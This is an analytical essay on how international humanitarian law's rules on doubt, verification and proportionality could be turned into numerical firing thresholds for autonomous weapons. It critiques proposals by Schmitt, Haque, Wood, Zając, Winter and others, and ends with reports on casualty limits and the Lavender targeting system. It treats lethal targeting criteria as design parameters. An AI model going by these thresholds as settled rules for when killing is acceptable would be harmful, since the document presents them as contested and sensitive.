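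The diplomats who negotiated the protocol between 1974 and 1977 did not settle how much doubt is allowed. Australia proposed that soldiers treat anyone whose status was in doubt as a civilian until they had established it. Belgium and Britain proposed that this protection lapse once there were reasonable grounds to suppose that the person was about to commit a hostile act. The conference adopted neither amendment. Three participants, Bothe, Partsch and Solf, conclude in their commentary that attackers must not act on mere speculation. A 60% probability that someone is a lawful target, based on good sensor data, is more than speculation but may still be too low to justify an attack.

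The presumption that a person is a civilian makes more sense as a default action than as a base rate. Treated this way, it requires a program to hold fire when the evidence leaves too much doubt. If the program instead started with a 100% probability that everyone is a civilian, no evidence could change that figure. Nothing in the treaty supports starting at 99% rather than 90%, and either figure would be badly wrong in a trench full of enemy soldiers.

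### National standards

Britain reads the rule narrowly. Its military manual gives people the benefit of the doubt only when "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the available information. Even then, the rule does not override the commander's duty to protect the troops or "preserve the military situation". Norway's manual has commanders weigh the doubt against the consequences of not attacking, as Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts explain in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). This is close to comparing expected utilities, but without assigning numbers to them.

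American forces in Afghanistan and Iraq needed "positive identification" before they attacked, which their rules of engagement defined as "reasonable certainty" that the target was a legitimate military one. Schmitt and Schauss find the term misleading, because "positive" suggests a fixed threshold. They also stress that governments can, as a matter of policy, make such rules stricter than the law. In 2013, for example, the White House required "near certainty" about both the target and the safety of non-combatants for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields.

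Earlier editions of the Law of War Manual, the Pentagon's legal guidance, denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. They argued that a presumption would demand unrealistic certainty and encourage enemies to hide among civilians. The Pentagon reversed this position in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's general counsel, wrote in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* that this was the third update since 2015, and that the manual does not necessarily reflect the views of the whole US government. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not seem to have published a later revision.

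The new text still gives no percentage. In a commentary for the same Articles of War series, Bill Boothby explains that commanders must honestly believe that the target is a military objective, but need not meet any fixed standard of proof. Some doubt does not necessarily rule out an attack. Boothby would have liked the Pentagon to add its view of how commanders should judge whether there is too much doubt to attack.

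Other critics think the revision went too far. Nasu and Watts point out that the treaty rules apply only when there is doubt, while the revised manual has soldiers start by assuming that everything around them is civilian. They worry that soldiers will hesitate when they should fire. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) also warns that the change could endanger civilians and soldiers alike. An article in Lawfare disagrees, arguing that the 2016 edition had already come close to stating the presumption. The practical change looks small, since the manual still relies on good faith and tolerates some doubt.

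How commanders handle doubt also depends on who is available to check targets, so checking can get weaker even if the wording of the manual stays the same. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon has cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

### Schmitt and Schauss's formula

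Schmitt, a law professor, and Schauss, a US Army lawyer, argue that no single level of certainty fits every attack. The more valuable the target, the more doubt they think the law tolerates. They express this as a condition that an attack must meet:

V(effect) × P(effect) > V(harm) × P(harm)

V(effect) is the value of what the attacker hopes to achieve, and P(effect) is the probability of achieving it. V(harm) is the value placed on the unintended harm if the target turns out to be civilian, and P(harm) is the probability of that harm. They then split up both probabilities:

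P(effect) = P(correct identification) × P(kill or damage) × nexus

P(harm) = P(misidentification) × P(kill or damage)

Schmitt and Schauss illustrate the terms with an insurgent commander who may be inside a building. Live drone video of the commander walking in makes a correct identification more likely than an informant's report from several days ago does. The probability of a kill depends on the weapon, the floor the commander is on, and whether the walls are wood or concrete. The "nexus" is the degree to which the commander's death would have the effect the attacker wants. It is low if the attacker hopes to cripple the group and an able deputy is ready to take over, but high if the attacker only wants to disrupt the group's communications for a few hours.

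Under simple assumptions, their condition is the firing threshold derived earlier. Let p be the probability of correct identification, and suppose that anyone misidentified is a civilian, so that the probability of misidentification is 1 − p. If the strike is equally likely to kill a commander or a civilian, P(kill or damage) appears on both sides and cancels out. What remains is

p × nexus × V(effect) > (1 − p) × V(harm)

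With nexus × V(effect) as B and V(harm) as C, the attack passes when p > C / (B + C), as before.

The kill probabilities do not always cancel. Suppose an attacker may be mistaking an ordinary house for a hardened bunker. The bomb would destroy a bunker only half the time but would certainly destroy a house. If B and C are equal, the threshold rises from 50% to 67%, because the bomb is more likely to destroy the target if the attack is a mistake.

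Schmitt and Schauss warn against using their formula mechanically, which is what a weapon programmed with it would do. They think no one can express the value of an attack's effect mathematically or calculate precisely how likely the effect is. They call their ideas tentative, offer no threshold of their own, and leave it to a reasonable commander to judge when there is enough certainty.

Their legal argument is also weak where they reason by analogy with proportionality, under which a large military advantage can justify a large expected harm to civilians. An attacker who applies the proportionality rule is already aiming at a lawful target, and the drafters wrote military advantage into that rule but left it out of Article 50(1). The British and Norwegian manuals support weighing doubt against military need, so the analogy is reasonable as an account of how some states behave, though less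 convincing as a reading of the treaty.

### Corn's tiers and Haque's minimum

Other lawyers have tried to say more about how much evidence an attacker needs. The law professor Geoffrey Corn proposed in 2012 to borrow standards from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits searches and seizures by the police. As Schmitt and Schauss summarise the proposal, the required information depends on the kind of target and the setting:

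| Target | Standard |
|---|---|
| Military personnel and equipment | Reasonable suspicion |
| Objects normally used for civilian purposes | Probable cause |
| Civilians taking a direct part in hostilities | Preponderance (more likely than not) |
| Unconventional targets outside an area of active hostilities | Similar to clear and convincing proof |

Soldiers and lawyers could learn four tiers more easily than a formula with five unknown values. But the standards come from policing, where mistakes are usually less serious. Officers who search the wrong house can apologise and leave. Under a preponderance standard, an attacker could kill someone with a 49% chance of being a peaceful civilian. Schmitt and Schauss argue that their own sliding comparison fits the law's case-by-case approach better than tiers do.

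Adil Haque, also a law professor, holds that before any attack on a person, the attacker must at least reasonably believe that the person is a lawful target. The evidence for this must clearly outweigh the evidence that the person is protected, and it must be reliable enough to justify forming a belief at all. The reliability requirement addresses the earlier problem that a probability alone does not show how much evidence is behind it. An 80% probability based on one blurred photograph might fail Haque's test even though the same probability based on several good sensors passes it.

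Above this minimum, the certainty required rises with the risk to civilians and falls with the danger of sparing a real enemy. Haque's example is a soldier who sees three armed men. If the men pose no immediate threat, the soldier must be "reasonably convinced" that they are insurgents. If they seem about to attack a similar number of people, the soldier need only be "reasonably confident". If they seem about to attack a much larger number, a reasonable belief is enough.

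The scale is steeper than an ordinary expected-utility threshold because Haque thinks killing an innocent person is worse than sparing a dangerous one who may then kill. A designer could approximate this by giving extra weight to C, but no weighting reproduces the minimum, since a large enough B can always bring the formula's threshold below it. Schmitt and Schauss criticize Haque for bringing moral philosophy into the law. The minimum also has a practical drawback, because it forbids shooting someone who is 40% likely to be about to blow up a crowded market.

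### A suspect who is probably a civilian

The three approaches give different answers when the target is valuable but the evidence is poor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a drone has followed a man to an isolated house with no bystanders nearby. Video and other intelligence give a 40% probability that he is an insurgent commander and a 60% probability that he is a civilian. A strike would kill him with probability 0.9. The value of crippling the group is 400, the nexus is 0.5 because a deputy might take over, and the value placed on a civilian's death is 100.

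Under Schmitt and Schauss's formula, the attack's expected effect is 400 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 72, and the expected harm is 100 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 54. The attack passes because the 40% certainty about the target is above the 33% threshold, where expected effect and expected harm are equal. If a very capable deputy lowered the nexus from 0.5 to 0.2, the threshold would rise to 56% and the attack would fail.

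Under Corn's tiers, the required certainty depends on what kind of target the man is, which is itself in doubt. If the attacker compares him to an enemy soldier, reasonable suspicion is enough, and a 40% probability might well meet that standard. If the attacker treats him as a civilian who may be taking part in the fighting, the standard is "more likely than not", which 40% does not meet. Haque's minimum forbids the attack whatever the man's military value, because he is probably not a lawful target.

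The table adds two cases with better evidence. In the last case, the suspect is an ordinary fighter whose death would be worth only 10 to the attacker, including the nexus. Corn's column assumes the preponderance standard.

| Suspect | Schmitt and Schauss | Corn | Haque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander, 40% likely | Attack | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| Commander, 70% likely | Attack | Attack | Perhaps attack, if waiting is not feasible |
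| Ordinary fighter, 70% likely | Hold fire (threshold 91%) | Attack | Hold fire |

Schmitt and Schauss's formula protects a suspected ordinary fighter better than Corn's tiers do, because it accounts for how little the attacker would gain. Their approach is therefore not always the most permissive.

The man in the house is still a serious problem for the formula. If a person is more likely than not a civilian, there would seem to be "substantial doubt", even on the British reading. The Pentagon's manual requires a commander to believe honestly that the target is a military objective, and an American commander who thought the man was probably a civilian could not believe that. Schmitt and Schauss accept that attackers must not act on speculation, but the 40% here rests on real intelligence, so that limit might not stop the attack. To use their formula lawfully, a weapon's designer would need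 to add a minimum probability that the target is a military objective, below which the weapon could not attack, whatever the target's military value.

### Programming a doubt threshold

Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, suggest that software could give values to sensor data and compute how likely a person is to be a lawful target. The probability would fall sharply if the person were the size of a child and rise if the person carried or fired a weapon. The machine would hold fire whenever the doubt reached a level that a human had set.

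The designers could fix one level of permitted doubt during development, and commanders would then use the weapon only where that level was reasonable. Commanders could also adjust the level before launch, for example to allow more doubt in an area full of enemy forces, or change it remotely after learning that displaced civilians had arrived. A more advanced weapon might adjust the level itself, allowing more doubt about a vehicle that is driving towards friendly troops.

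The proposed legal test is whether a reasonable human attacker with the same information would attack. People would still make the value judgements when they program the weapon and when they decide to launch it. The longer the weapon operates after launch, the less reasonable the decision to launch it becomes, because the weapon's settings may be based on outdated information about how people in the area live and move.

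A reasonable soldier's decision is an imperfect guide for an uncrewed weapon because it depends partly on the danger to the soldier. Firing early can improve a soldier's chance of surviving. An uncrewed weapon that isn't protecting people risks only hardware by waiting, so it should usually need a higher probability that its target is lawful than a soldier in the same place would. Schmitt and Thurnher recognise this advantage and suggest that such a weapon could hold fire until someone shoots at it.

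Their test could also seem to reward bad sensors, since a reasonable attacker with poor sensor data might make mistakes that a better camera would prevent. They answer this objection with the separate duty to verify targets, which requires commanders to make full use of the weapon's sensors and to add outside sources when doing so is militarily feasible and would measurably improve identification.

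Self-adjusting thresholds are harder to defend. Suppose C is 100, and the software raises B from 10 to 50 when a truck heads towards friendly troops. The firing threshold falls from 91% to 67%. The truck may be carrying attackers, but families fleeing the fighting also drive towards the safer side, and the weapon would give them less protection just when they are most likely to encounter it. Schmitt and Thurnher admit that measuring doubt precisely and accounting for the situation would be very difficult. Any threshold protects civilians only if the probability estimate is well calibrated.

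### Verifying a target that nobody has yet seen

Article 57 of the protocol requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify targets. A commander can fulfil this duty before launching a missile at a particular tank, but not before sending out a drone to look for tanks, because nobody knows yet which vehicles the drone will find.

The ICRC holds that the operator must complete verification before launch. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that this is impossible when the weapon selects the target. Sari divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and picking out the individual person or object. Because the duty to verify concerns the person or object the weapon selects, it continues until the weapon has found that target.

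With Trumbull's imaginary drone, for example, people can do much of this work in advance. They can decide that enemy armoured vehicles are lawful targets and test how often the drone mistakes buses for them. But at launch they know at best the base rate, because the evidence about a particular vehicle arrives later, when the drone may be out of contact. Nor can anyone fully assess proportionality at launch, because the expected harm around a target depends on which target it is.

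Sari's account describes the sequence accurately, but it leaves open the hard question of who finishes the verification. A drone that loses its radio link has to stop attacking if a human must finish it. Letting the drone finish it means that software performs part of a legal duty that falls on people, and the ICRC holds that people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine. The word "feasible" partly resolves this, since a human check is not feasible once the link is down. But the commander chose a weapon that would lose its link, so a lawyer could reasonably ask whether another weapon would have allowed the check.

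The ICRC's approach works in some places. If a commander can establish that everything matching the target profile in a stretch of sea is an enemy warship, they have little left to verify after launch. The approach works much less well in a town, where traffic changes by the hour.

### Whether expected misidentification breaches distinction

A commander who knows a weapon's error rate can predict that it will attack some civilians by mistake. Wood (2026) argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that this foreknowledge does not by itself make launching the weapon a breach of the duty of distinction.

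Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city. Most people inside are soldiers, but five to ten are civilians such as cleaners and secretaries. Wood stipulates that the centre is important enough for up to twenty civilian deaths to be proportionate. A precision-guided bomb would kill everyone inside and might harm workers in the office building next door. The alternative is a small armed drone that recognises uniforms very reliably and weapons less so. It would kill every soldier, but also three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol.

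One objection is that the drone singles out civilians and shoots them, whereas the bomb kills them incidentally. Wood replies that the principle of distinction governs attacks, which only people carry out. The commander directs either weapon at the same lawful target, the command centre, and knows that civilians inside will probably die. The drone makes no decisions in the legal sense and only carries out a process that the commander started. A bomb cannot distinguish a secretary from a soldier at all, so if poor discrimination made the drone unlawful, it would make the bomb unlawful too. Since the drone would kill fewer civilians, Wood concludes that the law would require the commander to choose it over the bomb.

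An expected-utility calculation also favours the drone if the only aim is to kill the soldiers. Both weapons kill all of them, but the drone kills fewer civilians, so it has the higher expected utility whenever civilian deaths have negative utility.

But the drone in the example has an obvious safer setting, which is to attack only people in uniform. It already recognises the soldiers by their uniforms, and its mistakes come from looking for weapons. If the commander could choose that setting, the drone would still kill every soldier and would probably spare most or all of the civilians. The duty to take feasible precautions would then seem to require it, even if Wood is right about distinction, because the commander could avoid a predictable error without weakening the attack.

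Wood's argument also depends on the command centre being a lawful target, because Wood treats everything the drone does inside as part of one attack on the building. Suppose the same drone roams a town looking for individual fighters and shoots a woman holding a broom in her yard. There is no command centre to attack, and the town as a whole is not a lawful target. On Sari's account, the duty of verification applies to the woman because the weapon selected her. Wood's reasoning is therefore much stronger for a raid on one military building than for a long patrol among civilians.

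Wood accepts strict limits on such patrols. In civil wars, where fighters often dress like everyone else, Wood applies Article 50(1) by having attackers hold fire until a person takes a direct part in the fighting, for instance by pointing a weapon at friendly troops. A machine can sometimes recognise such an act, but it will rarely recognise a lookout who reports troop movements by telephone. A cautious program would therefore treat the lookout as a civilian. The attacker loses some lawful targets this way, but the program does not have to infer from someone's clothes or location whether they are a fighter.

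## Putting numbers on civilian harm and military advantage

An attack on a target that is certainly lawful may still kill civilians nearby. The rule of proportionality limits those deaths, while the rules on doubt cover people whom a weapon mistakes for lawful targets. To apply proportionality by calculation, a weapon would need one number for the expected civilian harm, another for the military advantage, and a way to compare them.

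### Where the rule departs from an expected-value test

The proportionality rule compares the "expected" harm to civilians with the military advantage "anticipated". As an article in Just Security stresses, both words refer to what the commander could foresee, not to the attack's results. Expected utility is also based on what can be foreseen. A programmer might therefore write the rule as "attack only if the expected advantage is greater than the expected harm".

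That version is stricter than the law. The philosopher Maciek Zając (2023) explains that the drafters knew nobody could weigh harm against advantage exactly, so they prohibited only "excessive" harm. An attack is still lawful if the harm only slightly outweighs the advantage. Haque thinks this is ethically too lenient, and that soldiers should hold fire unless an attack is clearly proportionate.

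Suppose, improbably, that everyone agreed that destroying a certain command post was worth six civilian lives. The three standards would then give different answers:

| Expected civilian deaths | Expected-value test | Legal rule | Haque's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Attack | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| 7 | Hold fire | Probably allowed | Forbidden |
| 60 | Hold fire | Prohibited | Forbidden |

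In the first row, the expected-value test recommends the attack, but the law only allows it. The commander must still take feasible precautions, such as waiting for people to leave, and may decide not to attack for any other reason.

Nobody agrees on a number for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, because the two share no unit. Civilian harm consists of deaths, injuries and damaged buildings. Military advantage consists mostly of ground gained and enemy forces weakened, and its value depends on the commander's plan. Zając gives the example of a tank blocking a road. Destroying it matters a great deal if the road is the main route of an offensive, and much less if the commander has chosen another route.

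Philosophers call values incommensurable when no common unit measures them, but people can still compare such values roughly. Zając suggests that saving Notre Dame cathedral might be worth one life or ten, depending on whom you ask, but that sacrificing a thousand people for it would clearly be excessive. Reasonable answers can differ by a factor of ten or more, and anyone who claimed to know the exact number would seem a little irrational.

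Software can work with a range instead of an exact number. If reasonable people value the command post at from 2 to 20 civilian lives, a cautious designer could have the weapon attack only when the expected number of civilian deaths is below 2. This is roughly Haque's standard in numerical form. Somebody still has to decide which people count as reasonable, and that choice sets the bottom of the range.

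Another way to avoid exact numbers is to use categories. The legal writer J.D. Wright proposes classing both harm and advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial. Under this scheme, marginal harm is acceptable for a substantial advantage, and substantial harm is excessive for a marginal advantage. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed a larger grid of the same kind. Zając objects that commanders would then argue about the meaning of "moderate" instead of "excessive". Such a grid still makes it easier to treat similar cases alike.

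### Bentham's calculus for weapons

Winter, in *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law* (2018), argues that designers should build on the work of the English utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Under Bentham's "hedonic calculus", an action is right if it will cause more pleasure than pain, counting everyone affected. Winter holds that proportionality is the same idea, with military gain in place of pleasure and harm in place of pain.

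Soldiers use judgement to make sense of a vague word such as "excessive". Winter expected that machines would be incapable of such judgement for decades, so people would have to turn their own judgements into numbers before sending the weapon out. They would do this in three steps:

1. List everything that counts as gain or harm. Several governments count the advantage of a whole operation rather than a single strike. Winter accepts this if they also count the long-term harm to civilians, including harm to their mental health.
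2. Express the gain as lives saved and injuries prevented, so that both sides have the same unit. Winter takes this idea from the legal scholars Michael Newton and Larry May.
3. Score each gain and harm on Bentham's seven dimensions, which include its intensity, duration and certainty, the number of people affected, and the chance that it will lead to more of the same.

Teams of lawyers, ethicists and officers could set the values calmly in peacetime, whereas a soldier has to judge while frightened and under fire. Governments could also publish the values and agree with each other to give civilian harm extra weight. Winter thinks this might be easier than a ban on autonomous weapons.

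The proposal fits the legal rule less well than Winter suggests. Winter says proportionality requires the gain to outweigh the harm, which is the stricter test in the second column of the table above. A government could voluntarily program that test into its weapons, and this would probably spare some civilians, but it would be going beyond the existing rule.

Bentham's calculus also includes everybody's pain, even that of enemy soldiers. If an attack would kill 30 enemy conscripts to save 20 of the attacker's own troops, with no civilians nearby, Bentham's sum comes out against it. Proportionality does not apply to the attack, because the rule covers only harm to civilians and civilian objects. The claim that proportionality "simply is" a utilitarian principle is therefore too strong, since proportionality involves weighing good against bad but leaves out many of the people affected.

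Counting lives saved is the most useful part of the proposal, and it works well for some targets. If an artillery battery kills about 40 people a day in a town, destroying it a day earlier saves about 40 lives. The method works badly for a bridge, whose destruction might delay an enemy column by six hours. The number of lives this saves depends on what both armies then do, so an estimate might run from zero to several hundred. Zając notes that commanders can rarely estimate how many people an attack will save.

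Even when both the harm and the advantage are counted in lives, people disagree about how to weigh them. Zając recounts how an American captain, under fire with two wounded men, shot missiles at a building that he knew contained a mother and child. The philosopher Thomas Hurka holds that a nation should give its soldiers' lives and those of enemy civilians roughly equal weight. By that standard, the captain's choice was just about acceptable if the wounded men would otherwise have died, but it would not have been if the building had contained two mothers and four children. Someone who thinks soldiers accept risks that children do not would reject equal weighting.

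Winter asks how to compare one death with a dozen serious injuries and turns to Bentham for guidance, but Bentham lists only the dimensions to score, not how much one harm counts relative to another. A dozen serious injuries are worse than one death if each counts as a tenth of a death, but less bad if each counts as a twentieth.

Winter replies that governments already put prices on life. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation used a "value of a statistical life" of $9.6 million. This figure applies to small risks spread over many people. If 100,000 people would each pay $96 to reduce their own chance of death by one in 100,000, they would together pay $9.6 million to prevent one death on average. These people are pricing their own safety and get the benefit, whereas civilians near a target have not been asked what risk they would accept, and the military advantage usually goes to somebody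 else. The precedent shows that officials can use such numbers without absurdity, but it doesn't help them choose one for an airstrike.

### Whether experts agree on the numbers

Winter's proposal relies on teams of experts to supply the values. In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested whether experts would agree on them. They surveyed 289 academics from 11 countries who specialise in law or in the philosophy of morality and war, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 members of the American public (Israel Democracy Institute, *Study Reveals*). Everyone read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each.

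The researchers judged the reliability of the answers by whether people in the same group agreed, whether the answers changed when relevant facts changed, and whether irrelevant influences biased them. The academics and officers, unlike the public, responded well to changes in relevant facts. They also understood the principle in the abstract, but neither group reached reasonable agreement on the answers. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did.

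Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, describes the missing number as a coefficient that converts military value into a permitted number of civilian deaths. An expected-utility calculation needs this coefficient, and the team had hoped that experts would supply it, but the experts could not. Their success on the second criterion is still somewhat useful to a designer because it suggests that they can say which changes in a situation should raise or lower the permitted harm, even though they disagree about its level.

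The article in Just Security criticises surveys of this kind, arguing that the only reasonable answer to such short hypotheticals is "I need more information" and that most commanders would say the same. This is a fair criticism of any specific number that the surveys produce. Respondents may also have disagreed partly because they imagined different circumstances, in which case a fuller briefing would reduce the disagreement. But a designer who sets a weapon's values in advance does not know the circumstances of each attack either, so the surveys may be a fairly good model of the designer's decision, though a poor model of a commander's.

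Some of the researchers went further in a later article, *In Bello Proportionality*, arguing that the disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance. They suggest approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which concentrates on the character of the person who decides. That may be good advice for training officers, but it is hard to see how anyone would program it into a weapon. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute suggests a more practical approach, examining the process that led to the attack and the investigation that followed it.

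Asking the public would not produce a neutral number either, because people's answers vary with their politics. A government that set its weapons' values by opinion poll might have to revise them as the electorate's politics changed. Elad-Strenger, Statman and Kessler, in *Left-Right Ideological Differences in Moral Judgments*, report six studies in Israel and the United States. According to Petrova (2026), in *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war*, the researchers in most of these studies asked participants for the highest number of unintended civilian deaths that would be morally acceptable in a strike on a military headquarters in a populated area. Right-leaning participants consistently gave higher numbers than left-leaning ones, even when both countries were fictional and the participants were only observers. In the last study, the researchers showed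 participants data on what their own political side supposedly thought. This changed what participants believed about their side but not their own answers.

The disagreement also limits machine learning. Today's language models can write a fluent assessment of whether an attack is proportionate, so Winter's expectation about machines looks dated. But engineers need a large set of cases with agreed answers to train or test a program on proportionality, and Zając doubts that lawyers and ethicists could provide one. A program trained on the answers of one army's lawyers would learn that army's coefficient, and testers from the same army would judge it accurate.

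### Weights derived from simulations

If people cannot agree on the weights, software might derive them. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) propose this in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* for simulations that test a weapon in far more situations than people could assess one by one. People would choose the ethical measures beforehand and the final course of action afterwards, and the software would set the weights in between. Akay and colleagues add that an autonomous weapon could use the same method to decide whether to fire.

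The worked example compares two scenarios to determine which is more favourable for using an autonomous weapon. Each scenario is scored on force protection, which represents the military advantage of attacking, and on proportionality, where a higher score means an attack is more acceptable. The data are 1,200 values drawn from a statistical distribution in place of a real simulation. Variance measures how widely the values spread around their average.

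| | Force protection: average (variance) | Proportionality: average (variance) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 15 (7.0) | 4 (1.0) |
| Scenario 2 | 8 (2.5) | 10 (4.0) |

A scenario's total score is a weighted sum of its two averages, so the ranking depends on the weights, which Akay and colleagues calculate in three ways.

The first method weights each attribute in proportion to the entropy of its variance split between the two scenarios. For force protection, 74% of the variance is in Scenario 1 and 26% in Scenario 2, which gives an entropy of about 0.83 bits. For proportionality, the split is 20% to 80%, which gives about 0.72 bits.

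The second method compares these splits with a human expert's prior estimates, which were 70% to 30% and 10% to 90%. An attribute gets more weight the further its simulated split is from the expert's estimate. A third method compares the entropies with each other and happens to give equal weights.

| Method | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
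| Entropy of the split | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Departure from the expert | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Difference in entropy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

The second method reverses the ranking. The totals are equal when force protection has a weight of 6/13, or about 46%, and Scenario 1 ranks first at any higher weight. The data do not determine whether the weight should be above or below that point, so the ranking depends on the choice of statistical method.

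Variance is used to set weights because an attribute that hardly varies cannot help to choose between options. Akay and colleagues give the example of casualties that are high in every scenario, and conclude that casualties should then have less weight. This makes sense for ranking plans of attack. If three plans would each kill about 50 civilians, the number of deaths is no reason to prefer one to another, but it may be an excellent reason to reject all three. Once holding fire is included as an option, the deaths range from 0 to about 50. The variance therefore changes with the options being compared, even though 50 deaths are just as important in either case.

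Akay and colleagues write that an attribute should not get a high weight if its variance is similar for all options, but their first method gives such an attribute the most weight, because entropy is highest when the variance is split equally. A more common formula, which subtracts each entropy from its maximum of one bit, would reverse the effect. The weights would then be about 0.38 and 0.62, and Scenario 2 would come first by 9.25 to 8.15.

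The second method is flawed in a different way, because an expert who understood the weapon better would have removed the ethical attribute, proportionality, from the decision. If the expert had correctly estimated the proportionality split at 20% to 80%, there would have been no departure to measure, and proportionality would have had a weight of zero.

Akay and colleagues anticipate the main objection and accept that their weights do not measure importance as a person would. They assume that the decision-maker has already judged importance by approving each measure, and that the range of its scale reflects how much that ethical dimension matters. They also conclude from the reversed ranking that human judgement needs to be part of the process.

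This answer removes most of the method's apparent benefit. If the scales already express moral importance, adding the scores with equal weights would be enough. Applying weights of 0.07 and 0.93 afterwards makes one point of proportionality worth about 13 points of force protection, a rate the decision-maker never approved. Testers can sensibly use variance to choose which situations to study more closely, but it has no moral basis as a replacement for the coefficient that the experts could not agree on.

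### Which part of the judgement software could do

Zając gives people the task of comparing harm with advantage and asks what remains for the machine. The answer depends on splitting the proportionality test into three parts:

| Part | Question | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Collateral damage estimation | How much civilian harm will this attack cause? | Software |
| Military advantage | How much will the attack help? | Commanders and their staffs |
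| Excessiveness | Is the harm excessive in relation to the advantage? | Commanders, if necessary in advance |

Different people can do the three parts at different times. Armies already use software to predict blast damage, a task Zając describes as physics rather than ethics. An attack can also kill people indirectly, for example by cutting off a hospital's electricity. Zając would count these deaths and have staff officers load a map of power stations, waterworks and similar sites into the weapon, along with restrictions on attacking near them.

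Predicting civilian harm is only partly a matter of physics, because the harm also depends on how many people are inside a building. Suppose a house is empty nine times in ten and otherwise holds 15 people, all of whom an attack would kill. The average is 1.5 deaths. A weapon with a limit of two deaths would attack if it compared the limit with the average, but one such attack in ten would kill 15 people. If the limit instead required the chance of more than two deaths to be below 5%, the weapon would hold fire, because that chance is 10%. Zając leaves this part of the assessment to software, but choosing between the two readings of the limit is a value judgement, so a person has to make it.

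Zając then offers three ways for an autonomous weapon to comply with proportionality:

- Avoid the question. Commanders use the weapon only where there are no civilians, or program it to refuse any attack that would cause more than negligible harm to them. This would still allow most naval and almost all aerial combat.
- Decide for each target. A commander picks a particular target, judges how much civilian harm would be excessive, and gives the weapon that limit. The judgement expires when the situation changes, which may take a day for a railway line and an hour for a building in the enemy's front line.
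- Decide for each class of target. Commanders set a limit for, say, any enemy tank in one sector of the front, and revise it every few days. Zając calls this a "price tag".

The first two are fairly uncontroversial ethically, but they would keep the weapon out of many places where armies want to use it. The price tag has several critics. The legal scholar Markus Wagner says nobody can determine the value of destroying a radar installation in advance, and Louise Doswald-Beck says a factory is not worth "x civilians". Daniele Amoroso, whose book on autonomous weapons cites both, thinks price tags trivialise the judgement.

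Zając replies that nobody needs an exact value. Reasonable people agree that killing a hundred civilians to destroy one tank is nearly always excessive, and that killing one usually is not. Destroying a tank has some value almost anywhere because it weakens the enemy. A weapon that counted only this general value would underestimate the advantage when a tank was especially important at that moment, and so would hold back from some attacks that were justified.

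That last argument holds as long as the general value really is a minimum. It fails, as Zając acknowledges, if the crew has abandoned the tank or the enemy is about to surrender. The weapon can't notice either, so the commander has to allow for that. Suppose the limit for a working tank is three civilian deaths, and a third of the tanks the weapon finds are abandoned and have no military value. The average advantage is then two thirds of what the commander assumed. Reducing the limit in proportion would make it two deaths, but the weapon would still sometimes kill two civilians to destroy an abandoned tank.

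The gap between one civilian and a hundred is also large. Zając's reply establishes that some limits are clearly too high and others clearly acceptable, but a program needs a single figure. Price tags are defensible if commanders choose a figure near the bottom of the disputed range, but the experiments suggest that many experts would consider the attacks excessive if it were near the top.

Under Zając's scheme, people make the legal judgement and software only estimates the harm. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* likewise accepts that commanders may use software to estimate civilian harm, but insists that a person must determine whether the harm would be excessive. It also calls for that judgement to reflect the specific context. A limit on civilian harm set for one chosen building might meet this requirement, but one set for every tank in a sector probably would not, because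 the person setting it would not know whether civilians were sheltering beside a particular tank.

### Casualty limits as exchange rates

Armies have used numerical limits on civilian deaths for years, mostly for attacks that people carry out. A limit of ten for a type of target implies that planners don't consider ten civilian deaths excessive for such a target. Comparing limits shows roughly how much planners value one target relative to another. If the limit is two for an ordinary fighter and twenty for a senior commander, they are treating the commander as about ten times as valuable.

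American practice follows this pattern. New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) reported that the US might accept one or two civilian deaths to kill a member of al-Qaida who was plotting an attack, and more to kill Osama bin Laden. Military and civilian officials set the numbers, which are classified. Strikes expected to kill more civilians also need approval from higher ranks. The lawyer Michel Paradis illustrated this with a hypothetical scale on which a lieutenant can approve a strike expected to kill one civilian, a major ten, a colonel a hundred and a general a thousand. He called the scale an oversimplification.

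A limit of this kind determines who must approve a strike, but does not forbid any strikes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to The New York Times, air commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and the secretary approved them all. An autonomous weapon that has lost contact with its headquarters cannot refer a strike for approval, so the same number would have to be an absolute limit.

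The most disputed example is Lavender, an Israeli military AI system. In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the military had used it to identify suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad in Gaza. By this account, Lavender rated how likely each person was to be a militant and produced lists of suspects, but humans approved and carried out the attacks, so it is not an autonomous weapon. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the person was male.

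The same officers described limits on civilian deaths that commanders had set separately from Lavender's ratings. They said that in the first weeks of the war, the military allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant and, on several occasions, more than 100 for a senior commander. By these limits, a senior commander would be worth at least five junior militants.

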